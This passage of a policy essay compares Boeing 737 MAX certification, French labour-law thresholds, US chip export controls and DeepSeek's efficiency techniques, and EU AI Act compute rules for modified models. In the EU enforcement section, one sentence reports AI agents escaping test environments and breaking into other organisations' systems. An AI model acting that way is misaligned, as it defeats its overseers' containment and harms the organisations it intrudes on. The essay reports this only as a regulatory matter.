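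In December 2011 Boeing took on part of the cost directly by agreeing to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. It also agreed to reimburse training expenses beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator. The House committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, although that total appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the $1 million payment would have taken at most about a twelfth of the profit on each of Southwest's aircraft.

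In July 2014 Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision. In 2015 some FAA staff still thought that several of the MAX's systems would require simulator training.

### The choice in 2011

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been considering a completely new replacement for the 737 since 2005. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees that the right answer was probably a new small aircraft toward the end of the decade. He thought it would be hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737.

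That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told the company that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, but also agreed to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 with new engines. Boeing launched the re-engined 737 at the end of August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. The House committee's account has no separate figure for how much of that $7 billion difference was the cost of certification. A new aircraft would have needed years of design work and testing under any rules. The possible payment to Southwest, even at $400 million, is less than 6% of the difference, and Boeing agreed to it after choosing to re-engine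 the 737.

Certification and training rules probably gave Boeing more reason to modify the 737, but competition and development cost seem enough to explain the choice. The rules had a much clearer effect on Boeing's decisions after 2011 about what to put in the aircraft and how to describe it.

### How MCAS entered the aircraft

The 737 sits low because its designers in the 1960s expected many passengers to board by stairs and ground crews to lift luggage by hand. The NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To fit larger engines on the MAX, Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose was already high, adding thrust could push it higher and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken where the FAA requires resistance to increase smoothly.

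Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings. When these didn't solve the problem, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software used a sensor on the side of the fuselage that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

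In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the software. According to the minutes, if they emphasized that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorized to carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

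The description was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of the Speed Trim system, but no commercial aircraft had used MCAS before. Boeing had installed an earlier version on an Air Force refuelling tanker, the KC-46, with protections that the MAX lacked.

| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabilizer movements | One per activation | Repeated |
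| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Follow an emergency procedure to cut power to the stabilizer |

MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could act only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers approved a version that could act at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

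Hours after that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who granted the request didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It points out that its employees repeatedly named the system to the FAA, described it as new and told the agency that its range had expanded. The House committee accepts that the FAA received some of this information. But an international panel of aviation authorities, which the FAA set up after the crashes, found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the redesign. The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have examined the system separately if they had fully understood it.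 That review would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

### From a faulty sensor to two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. In response to the false reading, the MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX leaving Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people.

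Boeing had evidence that pilots might not react in time. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's later documents recorded this result and listed a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but Boeing never gave the FAA the slow result. In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorized representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS misfire, and Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

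The desire to avoid extra training therefore contributed fairly directly to the danger. Because the manual didn't mention MCAS, a crew could mistake its action for Speed Trim, as Indonesia's final accident report observed, even though MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) added that several alerts at once can make it harder for pilots to identify the right procedure. Some experts think the modern alerting system that Boeing avoided might have reduced the confusion.

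Other mistakes had nothing to do with the cost of certification. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the airline's maintenance staff missed the fault when they installed the sensor. On the aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot in the cockpit recognized a problem with the stabilizer and told the crew to switch off its power. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record the problem or the fix in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about either.

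By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost twice Aboulafia's estimate for developing a new aircraft. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### Would a new certificate have made the aircraft safer?

The House committee thinks certifying the MAX as a new aircraft might have exposed the danger, because reviewers would have looked at how all its systems worked together. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation disagreed. It asked a wide range of experts whether a new type certificate would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and reported that each of them said no.

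A Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect" because the amended certificate let the company leave out modern safety features. The engineer is right about the alerts, but a new certificate would not by itself have made Boeing share its simulator results or given the FAA more staff to study them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and it could have delegated much of the work on a new aircraft too.

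Regulators can also miss a serious fault when they certify an aircraft as a new design, as they did with Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. The 787 used a new type of battery, and regulators grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two battery failures. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment hadn't considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA hadn't noticed the omission.

Derivative aircraft also generally have a good safety record. The 737 NG was a derivative, and airlines flew it for two decades with few fatal accidents. Two crashes of one model can't show that derivatives are usually more dangerous. Their good record may be partly because manufacturers choose their safest and most successful aircraft to modify, so a fair test would compare derivatives with new designs of the same period.

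The case does show, more narrowly, that a small change can alter how a system behaves while its reviewers still treat it as familiar, which also matters for fine-tuned AI models whose behaviour changes unexpectedly. MCAS was a few lines in a list of 201 changes, yet it could take control of the aircraft's pitch from the pilots. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS and found no violation of its regulations, according to a draft the agency never finished.

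The international panel found that the process under the changed product rule worked for separate changes but didn't adequately cover their combined effects or their effects on the crew. This narrow scope was deliberate. In 2012 the FAA had replaced "changed product" in the rule with "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the new wording matched the agency's existing practice. The panel also noted that the FAA has no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements.

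### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a decision about a critical design feature. The Act also told the agency to work toward reviewing how modifications affect the whole aircraft.

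The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern cockpit alerting system after December 2022, but that month Congress exempted applications filed before the Act. The exemption let Boeing keep seeking approval for two more versions of the MAX with the old alerts, provided it made other safety improvements across the MAX family. As of August 2026, the eCFR text of the changed product rule still applied current standards only to "the change and areas affected by the change", and still allowed an exception where compliance would be impractical.

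## French labour rules, American chip controls and bolder innovation

The FDA and the FAA usually ask more of an unfamiliar product than of a modified one. French labour law adds a series of duties when a company reaches 50 employees, and the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Neither of these burdens depends on how new a product is, and both seem to have discouraged small innovations more than large ones.

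### Fifty employees

Until 2018, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. If it wanted to lay off nine or more people at once, it needed a redundancy plan supervised by the labour ministry. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied how these added duties affected patenting, using records from 1994 to 2007 on 182,347 companies that started with 10 to 100 employees.

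French companies bunch just below 50 employees. In 2000, about three times as many had 40 to 45 employees as had 50 to 55. The number of companies normally declines smoothly with size, but in France it bulges at 45 to 49 employees and then drops suddenly. The share of companies with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then climbs more slowly.

Companies just below the threshold could differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law, so the study used changes in foreign demand. If a company already exports cars to China and Chinese car imports rise sharply, its market grows through no effort of its own. For about 20,000 exporting manufacturers, the study measured how fast the countries they sold to were increasing imports of the same kinds of products from everywhere except France. On average, 10% market growth led to about 1.1% more patents two years later.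 Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, and the estimate for them is negative. The difference remained when the analysis allowed each company to have its own trend.

To estimate the total loss, Aghion and colleagues treated the duties as a tax on profits. Patenting rises with company size about 5% less steeply above 50 employees than below 45, which in their model corresponds to a tax of about 2.6%. A tax of that size would reduce French innovation by 5.7% and annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. About four-fifths of the loss comes from existing companies innovating less, including companies well above 50 employees, which pay the tax on any additional profit. The same flattening doesn't appear in British or American data, and neither country increases duties so sharply at 50 employees.

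The 5.7% estimate is imprecise. Varying the tax within its statistical margin of error produced results whose middle half ran from about 1% to 10.5%. The estimate also leaves out whatever workers gain from the duties, such as job security.

### Why a company that crosses the line goes further

In the model, a company grows by inventing new product lines, and it reaches 50 employees at about 14 lines. From then on it pays the 2.6% tax on the profit from all its lines, including those it had before. The table applies these values to lines that each earn a profit of 1. A minor invention adds one line and a radical one adds four, roughly as the authors assume.

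| Company before the invention | Gain from one new line | Gain from four new lines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lines, far below 50 employees | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 13 lines, just below 50 employees | 0.64 | 3.56 |
| 20 lines, above 50 employees | 0.97 | 3.90 |

For a company just below the threshold, the minor invention loses 36% of its value because it triggers a tax on the 13 older lines. The radical invention triggers almost the same tax but earns four times the profit, so it loses only 11%. The tax works much like the uniform charge in the earlier ratio example. *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, a 2021 column, says that a company willing to cross the threshold may as well "go large".

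To test this, the study separated the 10% of patents most cited by later inventors from the rest. The dip in patenting below 50 employees is clear for the less cited patents and barely visible for the most cited. The weak response to foreign demand appears only among the less cited patents. The results were similar with a measure of novelty based on how far a patent's wording differed from earlier patents in its field. The two measures have a correlation of only 0.1, so the second is a largely independent check on the first.

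The evidence that the duties discouraged minor inventions is stronger than the evidence that they spared radical ones. Highly cited patents are rare, and most companies file none in most years, so any effect on them would look small in the estimates. The estimated drop in the response to demand was 6.3 for the less cited patents and 0.2 for the most cited. If the duties had discouraged both in the same proportion, the drop for the most cited patents might be around 1, which is within the margin of error of the 0.2 estimate.

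There is also no clear evidence that companies produced more radical inventions than they would have without the duties. Radical inventions make up a larger share of the total near the threshold because there are fewer minor ones. The loss is still substantial, since even minor inventions have value. Adding the two types to the model reduced the estimated loss of innovation only from 5.7% to 5.3%.

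Some of the bunching may come from misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, argue that companies under-report their staff numbers to the tax authorities, and that the break at 50 employees doesn't appear in social security records once these are adjusted to match the labour rules. In an online appendix, Aghion and colleagues reply that up to 18% of the hours in those records are estimates, and that their 5.7% figure for the total loss compares companies well below the threshold with companies above it. The second point defends the 5.7% figure better than the results for companies with 45 to 49 employees, because some of those companies may really have had more than 50.

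When demand grew, companies near the threshold were also more likely to patent automation technology, which would let them produce more without hiring and so avoid the duties.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that Griffith and Macartney (2014) found the opposite. That study compared subsidiaries of multinational companies in countries with different levels of job protection, and found that strong protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. One possible reason is that job protection makes it expensive to dismiss staff when a project fails, and radical projects fail more often. That cost rises with a project's novelty, while the French duties depend on the number of employees, so the two kinds of labour law can push companies in opposite directions.

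### How DeepSeek saved computing

In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that the American government had barred it from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. To comply, Nvidia made a version called the H800, slowing the links between chips in the same machine from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) reports that Nvidia sold the H800 to Chinese customers until the government banned that too in October 2023.

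DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by company employees, describes how DeepSeek fitted the model to its hardware. The company's network was designed to connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand.

One of the main savings came from a design called a mixture of experts. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. In a "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into small networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1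 405B, a dense model from Meta. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

V3 also compresses its attention memory. A model stores a record of each earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, and Llama-3.1 405B stores about 516. For a document of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for Llama. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the compression lets the same chips serve many more users at once.

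The third technique was low-precision training, in which the chips do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory those numbers need and speeds up the calculations, but it adds rounding errors. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost about $5.5 million. That excludes earlier research and experiments.

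DeepSeek's 2026 models take the same savings further. The company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion per token and stores some parameters as 4-bit numbers. Its attention mechanism merges the records of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, uses only the most relevant merged records. When processing a million tokens, the model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory of the earlier V3.2. V4.1-Flash, a smaller model that DeepSeek released in September, stores about 890 bytes per token, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026).

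These are large changes to components, but V4 is still a transformer and keeps V3's mixture of experts with minor adjustments. By the definitions used here, it is somewhere between an incremental system and a novel one.

### Did scarcity cause these designs?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that "scarcity fosters innovation" and calls China's efficient training methods a direct result of the controls. This fits at least one of DeepSeek's decisions, which was to avoid splitting individual calculations across several chips during training, because that works poorly when the links between chips are slow. But this decision concerned how to divide the work, and the model's architecture would have been the same either way.

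The link between the controls and the mixture-of-experts design is less direct. Chips running such a model have to keep sending tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and Zhao and colleagues explain that the speed of the connections limits how fast the model can answer. Slow connections were therefore a reason to avoid the design, even though a shortage of chips was a reason to adopt it.

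To reduce traffic between machines, DeepSeek spread V3's experts over eight machines and sent each token to at most four of them. This changed the model itself to suit the hardware. However, Nvidia had slowed the links inside each machine, not the network between machines, so the limit would probably have helped with H100s as well. DeepSeek dropped it in V4.

Efficiency also pays without any controls, because a model that needs less computation is cheaper to run for every customer. Meta, which can buy the best American chips, used a mixture of experts in Llama 4, as *LIMINAL* (2025) describes. Llama 4 came out after V3, though, so Meta may have learned from DeepSeek. Other parts of the design have earlier origins:

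- The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the method of spreading experts across chips to work from 2021, before the controls.
- Llama-3.1 already reduced its attention memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share records, though it saved less than V3 did.
- Nvidia's own software had supported 8-bit training for some time, although no developer of a large open model had used it before V3.

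DeepSeek gives a different reason for V4's new attention mechanism. The computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, so very long documents and long chains of reasoning require too much of it. Developers with plenty of chips have the same problem. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's focus on efficiency has several causes, including limited computing power, limited capital and the government's priorities. The chip controls probably made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, but we can't tell from one company's history how much of this work it would have done anyway.

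An older American rule provides a better test of whether scarcity leads to research. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses, after removing 18 of the 77 product categories on its draft list. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the goods removed from the list. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Their patents rose both in technologies related to the restricted goods and in others. Related patents more than quadrupled among the companies' Chinese suppliers of restricted goods.

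Officials chose which goods to remove partly by their military importance, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The patent counts also don't show how novel the inventions were. Still, the evidence that losing access to an input can increase research is much stronger here than in the DeepSeek case.

Other restrictions have had the opposite effect. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods and technologies only under licence. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese companies produced fewer and less cited patents after the US government added them to the list. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Losing research partners reduces a company's ability to invent, whereas a company that loses a component can still try to replace it. DeepSeek, for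 example, lacked chips but could still read published research from around the world.

Chip scarcity can also slow development. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at companies that use advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Tencent said the same month that its next model would be late (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is also delayed, but *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) attributes this partly to OpenAI and Anthropic making it harder for rivals to train models on their models' answers.

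The controls may influence the direction of development most clearly through the choice of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), researchers already used Huawei machines for the later training stages of V4 models. Pre-training a leading model on these machines is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing.

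### How these burdens differ from a testing duty

The chip controls make computing more expensive whatever a developer builds, so they encourage designs that need less of it. A testing duty that costs more for unfamiliar designs pushes developers towards familiar ones instead. Suppose a developer can spend 100 on computing to train a familiar design, or spend 60 on research and 50 on computing for a new one. The table shows the total cost of each, using invented numbers.

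| Burden | Familiar design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 |
| Computing costs 50% more | 150 | 135 |
| Testing costs 5 for the familiar design and 40 for the new one | 105 | 150 |
| Both | 155 | 175 |

Expensive computing makes the new design the cheaper choice, while the testing duty makes it the more expensive one. DeepSeek's record is therefore no reason to expect a costly approval process to lead developers to invent new architectures too.

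The French case is more relevant to AI laws that impose duties above a certain amount of training compute. Developers might stop just short of such a threshold, and those that cross it would have a reason to go well beyond it. The effect could be weaker than in France, where hiring a fiftieth employee imposed duties on a company's whole business. A duty that applies to each model separately does not raise the cost of the models a developer already sells.

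French officials also didn't review the inventions, so companies never had to wait for approval or risk a refusal because a product was unfamiliar. The French results therefore can't show how that uncertainty affects developers. Developers can respond to the chip controls by designing models that need fewer chips, but better engineering reduces the cost of a mandatory test only if the regulator requires less when a design is easier to assess.

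## How European Union rules decide which AI models count as new

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models. How heavy these duties are depends mostly on how much computing was used to train the model and who trained it. Regulators don't have to judge whether a design is novel, whereas the FDA does for medical devices. A company that modifies somebody else's model usually has no duties under this part of the Act, while a company that trains a weaker model from scratch may have the full set.

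### Two compute thresholds

The EU measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, applies the AI Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

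| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None of those below |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model | Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model with "systemic risk" | All of the above, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

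The lower threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of its example models, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative. Some models above the threshold still aren't general-purpose, such as one that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. Developers who release a model's parameters under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

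The upper threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest. To succeed, the developer normally has to show that its model falls short of the most advanced current models. Since the best models keep improving, this should get easier over time for a model trained with a given amount of compute. A developer can't rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

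Many people think 10^25 is now too low. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to help their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July gave companies more time to meet other parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter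 into force*. The threshold appears to have stayed at 10^25 through early December.

A compute threshold can favor a new architecture that needs fewer operations. DeepSeek trained V3, its mixture-of-experts model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 250 billion operations per token. The total was 3.7×10^24 FLOP, well under the upper threshold. A dense model with the per-token compute of Llama-3.1 405B would need about 3.6×10^25 FLOP for the same text, which is well over the threshold. DeepSeek's low-precision arithmetic does not affect its total, because the guidelines count every operation equally.

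The count also leaves out exploratory research and discarded experiments, so a developer can try many new designs without pushing the finished model toward the threshold. When a developer trains a model to imitate another, often larger, model (distillation), the compute used to train the original model doesn't count either, but the compute used to generate private training data with it does. If a developer instead starts from another model's parameters, all the compute used to produce those parameters counts.

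### What the Commission can enforce

The Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations, tell a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described the change as the end of a grace period.

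Most of the delay comes from the developer's own testing, because the rules do not require a licence. The developer cannot be entirely sure whether the Commission will later find that testing inadequate, especially for an unfamiliar design.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent model developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

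That dispute could affect the cost of experimenting. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If it wins, a developer trying several new designs could have duties for models it never sells, while a company that fine-tunes one released model would be largely unaffected.

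### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the "provider", the company with the legal duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change. An outside company normally becomes the provider if its modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

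The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. For a dense transformer, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A fine-tune usually keeps the same P, so when we divide its compute by the original's, the parameters cancel and only the ratio of the two amounts of data remains. The rule therefore asks, in effect, whether the company trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the line is at 5 trillion, whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 800 billion.

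Few modifications were that large when the Commission wrote the guidelines in 2025, though it expected the number to grow. Composer 2 probably exceeds the limit. If only a quarter of its compute came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's original training did, which is nine times the limit.

Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 FLOP, so the one-third line is at 10^25. The table compares several projects.

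| Project | Compute used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside company fine-tunes the model | 5×10^24 | No provider duties |
| The same, but the company can't find out or estimate the original compute | 5×10^24 | Full systemic-risk duties |
| An outside company modifies the model heavily | 1.1×10^25 | Full systemic-risk duties |
| A company trains a new model | 5×10^24 | Basic general-purpose duties |
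| A company trains a new model | 1.2×10^25 | Full systemic-risk duties, unless it successfully contests them |
| The original developer trains the model further | 5×10^24 | Still the same model, but may need a new assessment |

The first fine-tune's total compute is 3.5×10^25 FLOP, nearly three times that of the larger of the two new models. It is probably more capable, yet its maker has none of the duties that the new model's maker must meet in full. For a company choosing between the two, compliance costs therefore rise steeply with novelty, the pattern that favours incremental work in the ratio example. Whether this changes the company's choice depends on how much the duties cost.

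The second row follows from a fallback rule. If a modifier can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's compute, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24, which a fine-tune of 5×10^24 exceeds. For an original model of 3×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 if the modifier knew that figure and 3.3×10^24 if it didn't, a thirtyfold difference. A modifier can therefore take on duties because the original developer kept its compute secret. Companies that want to avoid this have a reason to build on models whose makers disclose their compute, or publish the parameter and training token counts needed to estimate it.

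The duties that come with crossing the line also depend on the original model. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier only has to document its changes and the data it added. If it has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties. A modifier of the 3×10^25 model therefore goes from no duties to all of them when it crosses the line, much as French companies once did at 50 employees. A modifier planning to use 1.05×10^25 FLOP could avoid these duties by cutting its training compute by about 5%.

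Companies could also modify a model one after another. If three companies each added 9×10^24 FLOP to the model in the example, they would together add 90% of the original compute, but none would cross the threshold on its own.

### Large changes from small fine-tunes

The Commission reasons that a developer can foresee the effects of minor modifications and account for them when it assesses the original model, but can't foresee the effects of major ones. This reasoning would be sound if the compute used for a modification were a good guide to how much it changes the model.

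A modification can substantially improve a model at particular tasks while using far less compute than the EU threshold. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results on techniques for improving finished models, such as fine-tuning them to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, 1% is 3×10^23, about a thirtieth of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. Because the gains were on particular tasks, they don't show that a fine-tuned model matches one trained with five times the compute in everything. But a gain in a single skill, such as finding security flaws, can be enough to change a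 model's risks.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways to keep or improve a model's capabilities while using less training compute: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a smaller one, and using more compute when the model answers questions. The Commission partly addresses reuse by counting the compute used to produce borrowed parameters. Neither of its two thresholds counts the compute used to answer questions.

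Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier examines whether its changes add new risks or make existing ones worse. Under this test, a company that removed a model's safeguards could become responsible for the result even if it used very little compute, while a company that used a lot of compute to teach the model Estonian might not. They would also apply the test to product liability, so that whoever becomes the new provider under the AI Act also becomes the manufacturer that injured people can sue.

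Their test fits the purpose of the rule better, but it is harder to apply. A small company can estimate its compute from the number of chips it rented and for how long. To scan for consequences, it may need to run some of the evaluations that the one-third rule was meant to spare it. The European Commission leaves some room for a similar judgement, since it calls the one-third figure "indicative" in its guidelines and makes a significant change in the model the real criterion. But it also tells companies, in its published answers to common questions, that most fine-tuning won't make them providers, and a fine-tuner below the threshold would have good reason to rely on that.

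### When the original developer keeps training

The one-third rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. For the original developer, the guidelines count the large pre-training run and everything the developer later does to the model as one model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers keep fine-tuning, compressing and merging their models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

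If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, all of them could count as a single model under this definition, despite their different names and abilities. This could affect compliance deadlines. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply that deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Under that wording, a developer that kept improving an old base model would have up to two more years to comply than one that pre-trained a new model. For now, the rule gives established developers a reason to keep an old base model, though probably a weak reason compared with the commercial pressure to build a better model.

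The duty to assess systemic risks continues throughout a model's life, even when later versions count as the same model. Compute also accumulates, so a model that starts at 8×10^24 FLOP and gets another 3×10^24 of later training crosses the upper threshold.

More detailed rules on reassessment come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory has to update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, for example if:

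- further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use materially change what the model can do or how it tends to behave
- people begin using the model in materially different ways
- the model, or a similar one, causes a serious incident or nearly does
- better evaluation methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

A developer that changes its own model has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version, but it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still hold. A monthly update that fixes minor errors shouldn't trigger a new assessment, which answers part of Levine's objection to requiring fresh approval for every alteration. An update that makes the model much better at hacking should trigger one, even if it involved little training.

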